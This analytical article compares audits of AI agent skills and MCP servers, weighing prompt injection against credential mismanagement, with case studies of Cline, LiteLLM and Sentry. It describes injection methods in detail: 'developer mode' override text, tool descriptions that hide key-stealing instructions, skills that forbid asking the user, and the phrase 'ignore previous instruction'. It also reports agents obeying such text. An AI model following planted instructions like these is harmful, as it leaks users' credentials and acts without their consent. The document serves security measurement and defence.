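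The true number is probably higher, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If that sample is typical, they missed about 80 malicious skills. Most of the other candidates they rechecked contained code that hadn't run during the test, so they may have missed more.

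In February 2026, the software security company Snyk (2026) published an audit of 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. The article's headline reports prompt injection in 36% of them, but its table gives 2.6%. The 36% is the share of skills with any security flaw, from malware to careless password handling.

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), a companion article, reports that 283 skills (7.1%) handled credentials insecurely, which Snyk attributes to careless design. For example, a skill might tell the agent to print an API key or ask the user to paste one into the conversation. Snyk separately counts secrets written directly into a skill, but its figures for these conflict. The February article gives 10.9%, while *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account of the same audit by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7%. The higher figure is probably a copying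 error, because it matches the rate for suspicious downloads in the same table.

Snyk's team also confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. This is a minimum because the team didn't have time to check every flagged skill, according to its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

| Audit | Skills examined | Method | Credential faults | Injection | Confirmed malicious |
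|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 from SkillsMP | Keyword filter, sandbox, manual review | 3.1%, including deliberate theft | 0.1%, only where injected language alone leaked a credential | 0.5% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from SkillsMP and skills.rest | Fixed rules, then a language model | No separate figure | 0.7% | No figure for the full collection |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from SkillsMP and skills.rest | Pattern search, sandbox, manual review | 0.1%, malicious skills only | 0.02%, malicious skills that override the agent's instructions | 0.16% |
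| Snyk | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | Fixed rules and language models, some manual review | 7.1% insecure handling; 0.7% written-in secrets (corrected figure) | 2.6% | At least 1.9% |

### Why the rates differ

Some of the difference comes from the marketplaces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills but in none of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. They warn against comparing the two marketplaces directly, since they didn't scan the rest of skills.sh. Popular skills have also had more users who might have noticed a problem.

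Differences between marketplaces can't explain all the variation in these rates, because two audits of SkillsMP found different ones. In January 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193, or 0.19%. A month later, Chen and colleagues found 83 in a sample of 17,022, or 0.49%. Seven researchers worked on both papers, and both teams used a sandbox and manual review. But SkillsMP had more than doubled in size by then, and Chen and colleagues let each skill run for up to two minutes instead of one, and either change could have raised the rate.

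Snyk found insecure credential handling in 7.1% of skills and prompt injection in 2.6%, but these figures count different kinds of fault. The first mostly covers developers' mistakes, while the second covers hidden or deceptive instructions inside a skill. Careless credential handling is more comparable to carelessly exposing an agent to other people's injections. Snyk found that 17.7% of skills on ClawHub read untrusted content, such as web pages or social media posts. By that measure, exposure to injection is more than twice as common as insecure credential handling.

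That definition may be too broad, since reading web pages is often a skill's whole purpose. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compared results on 954 skills from skills.sh, though it presents a competing scanner and its developers have an interest in the outcome. Snyk's scanner flagged 326 of the skills, 169 of them only because they read outside content. SkillSecurer's scanner checks what a skill does with the content and what else it can access, and it flagged 168 skills in total.

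Many skills need a credential to work, and a scanner can mistake their use of it for theft. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), the maintainers of a skill library found that some scanner rules flag a skill for data theft whenever it reads its own API key and contacts its own service. The maintainers have an interest in defending their library, but Chen and colleagues' manual review, which cleared 907 of 1,427 suspicious skills, supports their finding.

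*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested a scanner from the networking company Cisco on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. That many false alarms would be a serious problem on a marketplace, where malicious skills are rare. If 16 of 10,000 skills were malicious, matching the 0.16% above, the scanner would catch about 15 of them and flag about 5,500 harmless skills at the same error rates.

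Scanners also give different results for the same skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills as malicious, but all five flagged only 33, about 0.1%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 81.9% of flagged skills on ClawHub had a warning from only one of three scanners.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* reported that 5.2% of skills had signs strongly suggesting malicious intent, but a follow-up a month later confirmed only 0.16% as malicious. The follow-up's sandbox missed some attacks, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Another reason for the gap is that many of those signs, such as collecting keys from environment variables, also appear in legitimate code.

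Manual checks reduce the false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces and flagged 620. A manual review confirmed 400 of these, or about 0.3% of all the skills scanned. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were previously unreported and came from marketplaces that already ran security checks, so the existing scanners were missing real attacks as well as raising false alarms.

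*Do Not Mention This to the User* labels 632 vulnerabilities in its 157 malicious skills, and 33.1% of these vulnerabilities are attacks through instructions. But only 24 of the 157 skills (15%) try to override the agent's existing instructions, and 16 (10%) use this as their main strategy. Someone could quote any of these percentages as the share of injection, depending on whether they count vulnerabilities, skills, or main strategies.

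Counting skills can also overstate how common credential theft is, because one publisher can release many copies of the same attack. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills by copying a template and changing the brand it impersonated. The researchers found that 107 of the malicious skills (68%) collected credentials, but at least 83 of those came from this publisher. Of the 72 malicious skills from other publishers, at most 24 (a third) collected credentials.

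Several audits found the same campaigns. *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills as likely malicious, or 1.9%, the same rate as Snyk's. But both audits list skills from the accounts zaycv and Aslaep123, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had found different attackers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also counted a malicious skill again if its author republished it under a new name, and one party had produced more than 40 skills from the same pattern.

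### How malicious skills use instructions to steal credentials

Snyk reports that all of the skills it confirmed as malicious contained malicious code and that 91% also used prompt injection. In its example of how the two could work together, a hidden instruction first tells the agent that it is in developer mode and should ignore security warnings. The skill then directs the agent to run a setup script, which copies the user's credentials to the attacker. Without the first instruction, the model might have refused to run the script. If the attack works, the attacker has both hijacked the agent and stolen its keys.

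In one pattern Snyk found, the setup instructions include a command written in code that a person can't easily read. When the agent runs it, the command sends the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the attacker.

Auditors differ on whether a disguised download command counts as prompt injection. Snyk's scanner labelled one skill a likely injection because its installation steps contained a disguised command to download and run a program. *Do Not Mention This to the User* has separate categories for downloading code, disguising it and overriding the agent's instructions. By its count, only eight of the 157 malicious skills both downloaded code and tried to override the agent's instructions. The gap between the 91% and the 15% above therefore doesn't show that the two sets of attackers behaved very differently.

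*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. It describes most of the set as conventional malware packaged as skills, and notes that the set reflects a few large campaigns. If the user reads the instructions and installs the fake prerequisite, the attack can work without fooling the model.

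The attackers' aims are more consistent than their methods. In *MalSkills*, 89.8% of the confirmed malicious skills stole data or sent it out. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless purpose. Most either searched the computer for passwords and keys or installed malicious software.

Other attackers give the agent malicious instructions instead of stealing a credential. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes an email skill that told the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of certain messages and added, "do NOT ask user permission". The agent already had permission to send email, so the attacker could read the messages without a password. Another skill, for Slack, barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

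## What audits of tool servers and configuration files find

Audits of MCP servers vary as much as audits of skills, again because auditors count different things. They can read a server's documentation, search published configuration files for keys, or connect to running servers over the internet. If the instructions told Ana to supply a long-lived token, an audit of documentation would record a risky practice even if she kept that token secret. A search of public files would find the token only if someone published her project folder. A scan of the internet would miss her server if it ran on her laptop.

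### What the documentation asks for

Astrix, which sells software for managing agents' credentials, studied the documentation of open-source servers and reported that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static ones (API keys or personal access tokens) and 8.5% use OAuth (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*).

Skverer's team downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to classify each repository, based on its README, by whether it contained a real server and which credentials it needed. About 30% didn't contain real servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. The team favoured repositories with many stars (users' bookmarks) because GitHub returns only the first 1,000 results of a search. The team didn't run the servers or read their code, and it published no error rate.

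The 88% figure is the least reliable, because it includes 26.4% of servers for which the model couldn't identify the type of credential. Skverer concedes that the model probably misjudged whether some servers need a credential. The finding that static keys outnumber OAuth is more reliable, because even if every unidentified credential were OAuth, the total for OAuth would be about 35%, well below the 53% for static keys.

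Skverer also found that 79% of servers that use API keys take them from environment variables. This figure doesn't measure how many keys are stored in plaintext files, because a user can type the key into the configuration file's `env` section or set the variable elsewhere, and the server receives it the same way.

### Keys in public configuration files

A static key is a risk even before it leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts keys that have leaked in new code on public GitHub. In 2025, the company found 24,008 different secrets there in MCP-related configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked at the time.

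GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular servers, which often tell users to put a key in the configuration file or a database password in a connection string.

An auditor can check whether a key works by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, did this with GitHub tokens from mcp.so, a public directory of MCP servers. They used each token to request information about their own GitHub account, so they didn't need to look at the token owner's data. They counted a token as valid if GitHub returned the information and invalid if it replied "Bad credentials".

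GitGuardian needs a different test for each service to check whether a secret works, and it has seen keys for more than 1,270 providers. It has no automatic test for many passwords and custom tokens. Among its business customers' open incidents, 46% of the secrets it rated critical had no available test. Some of the other 21,891 secrets in MCP files may therefore work too.

A successful test shows that a service accepts the key, but not that anyone has stolen it or could do much with it. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, such as those for test accounts. Its web summary, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, lists the most common valid secrets in MCP files. Keys for three web search and retrieval services, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, make up 34%. A thief could use these to run up a bill, but probably couldn't read a company's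 files. PostgreSQL connection strings, which can open a database, make up 14%, or about 300 secrets, though some of those databases may hold only test data.

GitGuardian doesn't say how many MCP configuration files it scanned, so we can't tell what share of them contained a key. The 24,008 secrets are less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets it found on public GitHub that year. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 configuration examples (0.16%), and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. When they later repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

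Public files may not represent private ones. GitHub blocks some recognisable keys before a developer can publish them, and many configuration files never leave the developer's computer. GitGuardian found at least one secret of any kind in 5.6% of public repositories, compared with 32.2% of internal ones. The internal repositories probably belong to GitGuardian's customers, so they may not be typical of other companies' repositories. If MCP files follow this pattern, private files are much more likely to contain keys, but a thief has to get into the company's systems or a developer's machine to read them.

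Coding agents can also contribute to key leaks. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits (saved sets of code changes) that listed Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long, which gave them more chances to include a key. By December, its leak rate had fallen to roughly the human level.

### A configuration entry and its safer form

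Suppose Ana follows a typical setup guide for GitHub's MCP server. Her configuration file might contain this entry, shown here with a dummy token:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "command": "github-mcp-server",
      "args": ["stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "DUMMY-TOKEN-12345"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

In Claude Code, she could replace the token with a reference to an environment variable:

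```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "command": "github-mcp-server",
      "args": ["stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "${GITHUB_TOKEN}"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

If a colleague published the second file, a stranger would learn the variable's name but not the token. The change would prevent the kind of leak that GitGuardian counted, as long as Ana didn't publish the token in another file.

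It wouldn't protect her against much else. Malware running under her account could still read the variable or the file where she set it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a compromised server that gets the agent to list every environment variable and then sends the keys to an attacker. A planted bug report would also still work, because the agent would have a valid token.

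Astrix offers a free program that fetches the key from a vault, an encrypted store for credentials, when the server starts, so no file on Ana's computer needs to contain the key. But the program passes the key to the server through an environment variable, so a compromised server can still read it. Skverer also notes that the program doesn't narrow the key's permissions or make it expire sooner.

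*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, recommends OAuth because it can give a server short-lived tokens with limited access. However, some services don't support OAuth, so the servers that connect to them still need API keys.

Moving keys from laptops to a hosting service can create a more valuable target. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, which lists and hosts MCP servers, that exposed a token with far too much access. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach thousands of customers' keys.

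### Servers that let anyone in

Some remote MCP servers let anyone who finds their address call their tools, and the server may use its own credential to carry out the request. The caller doesn't have to steal a key or fool a model. Including missing authentication in the credential total would make credential mismanagement look more common than it is, because that total covers plaintext secrets, long-lived tokens and over-broad permissions.

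*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.6% of 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a static token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth. The team used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers, sent each one the request that an MCP client uses to open a session, and counted those that replied as a live server would. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers counted as live and found one false positive.

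Many open servers may be harmless. Most of the servers in a random selection examined by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database server, where anyone who could connect could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. This was a serious exposure, although nobody had to compromise an agent to reach the data.

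Servers that use OAuth can have serious flaws too. The researchers tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each. In 96.6%, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register with a server without prior approval. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, so the best-protected servers may be underrepresented.

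*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. The paper calls these "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a static key. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential found 106 of 464, or 23%. Padilla's selection also inflates the 91.8%, because the tests excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, which would have removed many well-protected servers.

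Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run operating system commands without a credential. If they work as described, a stranger could take over the machines they run on. The count relies largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and it doesn't measure how many servers are at risk, because one server can offer many such tools. The set of servers also changes quickly, with 41.6% of those in one scan gone three days later.

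### Poisoned tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the tool description that a model reads when deciding whether to use the tool. *MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests for this attack, classifies it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

Li and Gao built an example tool that adds two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read the user's private key for logging in to remote machines, then put the key in an extra field called "sidenote". A model that followed these instructions would send the key to the server's owner along with the numbers. A poisoned description can also affect other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together. For example, it could include an instruction to send every email to the attacker's address, which the model might follow even if the user never asked for the poisoned tool.

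To look for such descriptions in public servers, Li and Gao searched four directories for phrases similar to "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that demand the model's attention. They found 18 suspicious servers, most of them demonstrations. Six of the 18 were on mcp.so, where the researchers had also searched for leaked tokens, so we can compare the two faults in one place:

| Fault on mcp.so | Number found | What the researchers learned about them |
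|---|---|---|
| Leaked GitHub token | 9 in 5,659 configuration examples (0.16%) | 5 still worked |
| Suspicious tool description | 6 in 8,484 entries (0.07%) | 4 were demonstrations; 2 could confuse the agent about which tool to use |
| Abandoned GitHub name that an attacker could claim | 209 | 111 deleted accounts and 98 renamed ones |
| Exploitable flaw in the code | 377 in 8,484 entries (4.4%) | 37 of 41 checked by hand were real |

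Leaked tokens were more common than suspicious descriptions, and none of the six descriptions appears to have been a real attack. But both counts are very small, and each search could easily have missed cases. The search for descriptions used a list of phrases, so an attacker could avoid it by using different words. The data also dates from June and July 2025, when the directory was growing quickly. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* shows that mcp.so grew from 714 servers in January 2025 to 16,098 in July.

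The other faults in the table were far more common. When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, the directory may keep linking to the old name. An attacker who registers that name can then publish a malicious server at the linked address. Similarly, someone who steals a leaked GitHub token with write access could add poisoned descriptions to the owner's genuine server.

By contrast, Padilla's scan flagged tool poisoning and prompt injection more often than exposed tokens. Of the 414 servers, it flagged 47 (11.4%) for tool poisoning, 22 (5.3%) for prompt injection through a tool's output and 18 (4.3%) for exposing tokens. The tests were automatic, and Padilla hasn't measured their error rate. One test flags a server if its tool definitions change between two requests without notice, which could happen in an innocent update. Another can flag a server that repeats the tester's text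 in its reply. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand, but that total covers every kind of fault.

Li and Gao looked for suspicious wording in descriptions, while Padilla also flagged servers that behaved in ways an attacker might exploit. The gap between 0.07% and 11.4% therefore doesn't show that attackers had poisoned far more servers by 2026.

A suspicious description becomes a successful injection only if a model obeys it. In Li and Gao's tests, with five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4 in the coding program Cursor always followed descriptions that told it to misuse Cursor's own tools. GPT-4o, in a similar program called Windsurf, did so only once. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

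Scanners that focus on descriptions also miss most other kinds of malicious server. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught only four, all with poisoned descriptions. The scanner also has to launch each server it scans, so malicious startup code can run before the scan finishes.

Even a perfect scan for poisoned tool descriptions would miss injections that arrive in other content. Invariant Labs used a planted issue to steal private data through GitHub's own MCP server, whose tool descriptions were harmless. Padilla's study explicitly excludes such attacks.

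### Who ran the audits, and whether they agree

| Audit | Sample and method | Credentials and authentication | Injection | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer (Astrix) | 5,205 repositories; a language model read the README files | 53% rely on static credentials | Not measured | None published |
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub; automatic detection and validity tests | 24,008 secrets, at least 2,117 valid | Not measured | Under 1% false positives for secrets in general, by its own estimate |
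| Li and Gao | Entries on mcp.so; secret scanner and phrase search | 9 leaked tokens, 5 valid | 6 suspicious descriptions | Missed cases not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers; connection test | 40.6% without authentication, 29% with static keys | Not measured | 1 false positive in 100 |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers; automatic security tests | 4.3% flagged for exposing tokens | 11.4% flagged for tool poisoning | Not measured |

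Astrix and GitGuardian both sell remedies for the problems they report. Li and Gao are at the University of Delaware, and most of Zhou's team is at Fudan University. Padilla describes himself as an independent researcher but tested the servers with his own open-source scanner.

The independent studies report different rates of OAuth use. Padilla found it on only 8.2% of the servers tested, close to Astrix's 8.5%, but the selection probably left out many well-protected servers. Among the servers that required authentication in Zhou and colleagues' study, about half used static keys and half used OAuth. In Astrix's sample, static credentials outnumbered OAuth by six to one. The types of server may explain some of the difference. A remote server with many users needs a way for each user to sign in, whereas someone who runs an open-source server on a laptop can supply a key. The studies also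 took place at different times.

Li and Gao's search supports GitGuardian's finding that people publish working keys, but the search is too small to check GitGuardian's total. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) adds some support because its scan of the code of 10,655 servers found leaked bearer tokens, API keys and plaintext login details. Ganesan quotes both companies' figures but doesn't independently confirm them.

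Neither Astrix nor GitGuardian looked for poisoned tool descriptions or tested whether agents would obey planted text. Their figures are good evidence that risky credential practices are widespread, but not that these practices are a more common weakness than prompt injection.

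## Compromises with several causes, and how they are counted

Audits look for each weakness separately, but an attack can depend on several at once. GitLost, for example, needed both a planted issue and a workflow with too much access. The counting rule determines whether such a case counts towards prompt injection or credential mismanagement. Three cases from 2026 show how much the rule matters: a stolen publishing token at Cline, a backdoor in LiteLLM and a demonstrated attack on coding agents that read error reports from Sentry.

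### The stolen token at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Users install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, where anyone with the right token can publish a new release. On 17 February 2026, someone outside the company used one of Cline's tokens to publish a release. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

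OpenClaw isn't malicious, and a researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low. But an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who updated.

The thief may have obtained the token through prompt injection. In December 2025, Cline had set up an automated issue handler, an agent running on Claude that read every new issue on its public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found a way to get from there to Cline's publishing tokens. Khan's *Clinejection* describes the route, which in outline is:

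1. An attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title.
2. The issue handler follows them and runs the attacker's code on a temporary machine.
3. The code plants altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that Cline's automated jobs share.
4. The job that publishes a test version of Cline every night loads those files, which gives the attacker access to its publishing tokens.

The issue handler had no publishing token and only narrow GitHub permissions, but the shared cache let an attacker get around both limits. The nightly job's tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, which was more access than publishing a test version required. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code every time.

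Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no response from Cline, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the issue handler within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. npm's management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought it had revoked them all. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working Cline tokens. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all its tokens. The unauthorised release appeared six days after that reply.

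This attack clearly required credential mismanagement, because the release depended on a token that Cline should have revoked eight days earlier. The evidence for injection is weaker. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he couldn't tell whether they had come in through the issue handler, which he considered the most obvious path. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

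Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is more definite, reporting that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. But Cline had removed the issue handler by then, so the thief had almost certainly taken the token earlier, or got it from someone who had. Injection probably started this attack, but that has not been established.

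Public records describe the case differently. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker reportedly used prompt injection and the cache to obtain the token. Someone counting advisories would probably file the case under credentials, while someone counting AI incidents might file it under injection, and either choice would fit the record.

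### The backdoor in LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one gateway, and dozens of agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two backdoored versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a server that didn't belong to LiteLLM.

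Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built its software. LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use, so the build picked up a compromised one. All the build's steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived tokens for publishing releases, so the scanner could read tokens it didn't need. The attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

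Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, don't mention prompt injection at any step in their account. They presented that account as their understanding at the time, while Google's Mandiant was still investigating.

Accounts differ on how long the backdoor was available. Help Net Security, relaying OWASP's survey, reports nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, gives the same number in 46 minutes. LiteLLM's own estimate is about 40 minutes, so the shorter period is probably right.

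The number of victims is also uncertain. An automated build can download the same package many times, and some machines may have held no valuable keys. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline count is about nine times the number of downloads, so it may include pipelines that used LiteLLM but never installed the bad versions.

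Sources also disagree about who was responsible. Help Net Security names hackerbot-claw, an autonomous attack bot that supposedly took the token through Trivy's build system and published the backdoored versions without human direction. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a campaign that had already compromised Trivy and the internal GitHub account of its developer, Aqua Security. LiteLLM names no attacker.

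Both attributions could be partly right if the bot broke into Trivy first and TeamPCP used that access later, but these accounts don't establish that. Datadog's attribution seems more reliable. Help Net Security also writes that people who installed the update received the bot, but LiteLLM and PyPI describe malware that steals credentials.

Whether a bot or a person carried out the attack makes little difference to the count. According to Help Net Security, the attacker got in through badly configured build jobs, so nobody had to hijack an agent. Under the definition used here, the case still counts as a compromise of agents to the extent that the stolen keys belonged to agents. LiteLLM also serves ordinary applications, so some of the thefts had nothing to do with agents.

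### Fake error reports through Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from websites and other software. Each project has a data source name (DSN), an address that includes a key, and the software sends its reports there. A website that reports errors from visitors' browsers has to give those browsers the key, so anyone can find it in the site's code.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) shows how an attacker could use this key to submit a fake error report containing instructions that look like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. Once a developer asks a coding agent to investigate, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, takes the instructions as guidance and runs the attacker's code with the developer's access. Tenet lists Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens among the secrets the code could reach.

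Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and reports that more than 100 agents acted on fake errors in controlled tests. TechSpective (2026) says the agents came from more than 100 organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion. A success rate can't be calculated without the number of agents that received a fake report. The tests show that the attack works on real companies' agents, but the case is a demonstrated attack, not an incident in the wild.

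### Whether a public key can be mismanaged

Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says that a DSN is safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read anything. The page acknowledges that anyone can use a DSN to send whatever information they want, but describes such abuse as rare. SailPoint, an identity software company, gives instructions for revoking a compromised DSN and recommends checking that DSNs aren't exposed in public repositories. An auditor who followed SailPoint would count every visible DSN as a leaked credential, while one who followed Sentry would count none.

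Sentry's classification is better for this comparison. A website that reports errors from browsers can't keep its key secret, and the key's permissions are already narrow. The key may stay valid for years, but replacing it wouldn't help, because the new one would appear in the same public code. Revoking it would also stop the site's own error reports. A planted issue works just as well in Ana's public bug tracker, which requires no shared key. The key matters only because it lets a stranger's text reach the agent, much as an email address does.

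Sentry's limits allowed a stranger only to submit reports, whereas Moltbook's public database key lacked such limits. Submitting a report was still enough for the attack.

Sentry's argument has a gap, though. Fake reports were mostly a nuisance when only people read them, but they become dangerous when an agent that can run commands reads them too. The fault is in how the agent treats the report and what the agent can do afterwards. TechSpective notes that Cloudflare and Datadog use public keys in a similar way. Counting all such keys as mismanaged would add many websites to the credential total without identifying a mistake their owners could correct.

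### Three counting rules

An analyst could classify these cases in at least three ways:

- Count the first step, meaning whatever gave the attacker a way in.
- Count the cause nearest the agent's decision, meaning whatever led the model to choose the harmful action.
- Count every necessary cause, meaning everything without which the harm would not have happened.

The table applies each rule to the three cases, assuming that injection started the Cline attack. For Sentry, it treats running the attacker's code as the harm. "Credentials" includes overly broad permissions.

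| Case | First step | Nearest the agent's decision | Every necessary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Injection | Injection | Injection, credentials, shared cache |
| LiteLLM | Compromised scanner | No agent made a decision | Compromised scanner, credentials |
| Sentry | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| **Total for injection** | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| **Total for credentials** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
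| **Total for other causes** | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Prompt injection leads credential mismanagement two to zero if the analyst counts either the first step of each compromise or the cause closest to the agent's decision. If the analyst counts every necessary cause, the two are tied.

When a case can have several causes, the shares can add up to more than 100%. Here, injection, credentials and other causes each contributed to two of the three cases, or 67%, so the shares add up to 200%. A reader who saw only that injection contributed to 67% of attacks might assume that credentials contributed to at most 33%. Reporting the overlap as well is clearer. One case involved both injection and credentials, one involved injection but not credentials, and one involved credentials but not injection.

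Small, reasonable changes in the assumptions break the tie. Credentials lead by two to one if the thief got Cline's token without using the issue handler, or if the analyst leaves out Sentry because it was a demonstration. They lead by three to two if the harm in the Sentry case is the theft of the developer's keys, because the agent had to be able to reach those keys. These three cases were chosen because their causes are mixed, so they can't show how common either route is.

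### Problems with each rule

Which step counts as the first depends on where the analyst starts. The attack began with a compromised scanner for LiteLLM, a bad package for a company that installed LiteLLM, and whatever let the attackers into Trivy for Aqua Security. An analyst who started with the unauthorised upload to PyPI would count a stolen token as the first step and classify the case under credentials. Analysts could make their counts consistent by agreeing on a starting point, such as the first event that affected the organisation they are studying.

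Counting only the cause nearest the agent's decision almost guarantees that injection will account for more compromises than credentials. A stolen token doesn't influence what a model decides, so a theft that bypasses the agent is either left out of the count or recorded as having no agent decision. This is why the table's column for this method has only two cases. An analyst could correctly report that injection caused 100% of them, but a reader might not realise that the largest of the three attacks was missing.

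If an analyst counts every necessary cause, almost anything can qualify. The attack on Cline might not have happened if someone had answered Khan's report in January, or if npm's page had shown the active token. The analyst needs to choose a list of causes in advance and check every case against it. Otherwise, they can search each attack for a favoured cause and ignore the others.

This rule can also miss causes when an attacker has a backup. Suppose a stranger steals Ana's token and also plants an issue that makes her agent publish the same payment code. If either method would have worked alone, neither was necessary, so the rule would record no cause. An analyst can fix this by also counting any method that would have been enough on its own.

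### Which rule suits which purpose

Counting compromises by their first step helps explain how attackers get in. A security team could use these counts to decide what to monitor, or to see whether attackers are moving from stolen tokens to planted text. But the counts don't show why some break-ins do more damage than others. In Cline's case, a count of first steps would include the issue handler that gave an attacker a way in, but not the neglected token that made the later release possible.

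The cause nearest the agent's decision is more useful to a developer trying to improve a model. The Cline and Sentry attacks include text that a model should have ignored, whereas training a model would not have prevented the LiteLLM theft, because no model took part in it. Wang and colleagues require that the agent itself acted, which suits a similar purpose but would be a poor rule for estimating how many agents lose their credentials.

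A defender choosing what to fix should count every necessary cause, because removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. The count only identifies the options, so the defender still has to consider how much each fix costs and how reliably it works.

Cline removed the issue handler, stopped using the cache in jobs with publishing tokens, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that proves which automated job published each release. It now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. LiteLLM began separating the steps of its build, pinning the versions of the tools it uses, and moving to short-lived credentials.

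When injection and credential mismanagement tie, as they do in the table, fixing credentials first is usually better, because a service will reliably reject a revoked token, while training can't make a model reliably ignore every planted instruction. Rizwan compares giving a model command-line access while it reads strangers' text to giving every GitHub user that access. Cline could remove the access regardless of how the model might respond to the text.

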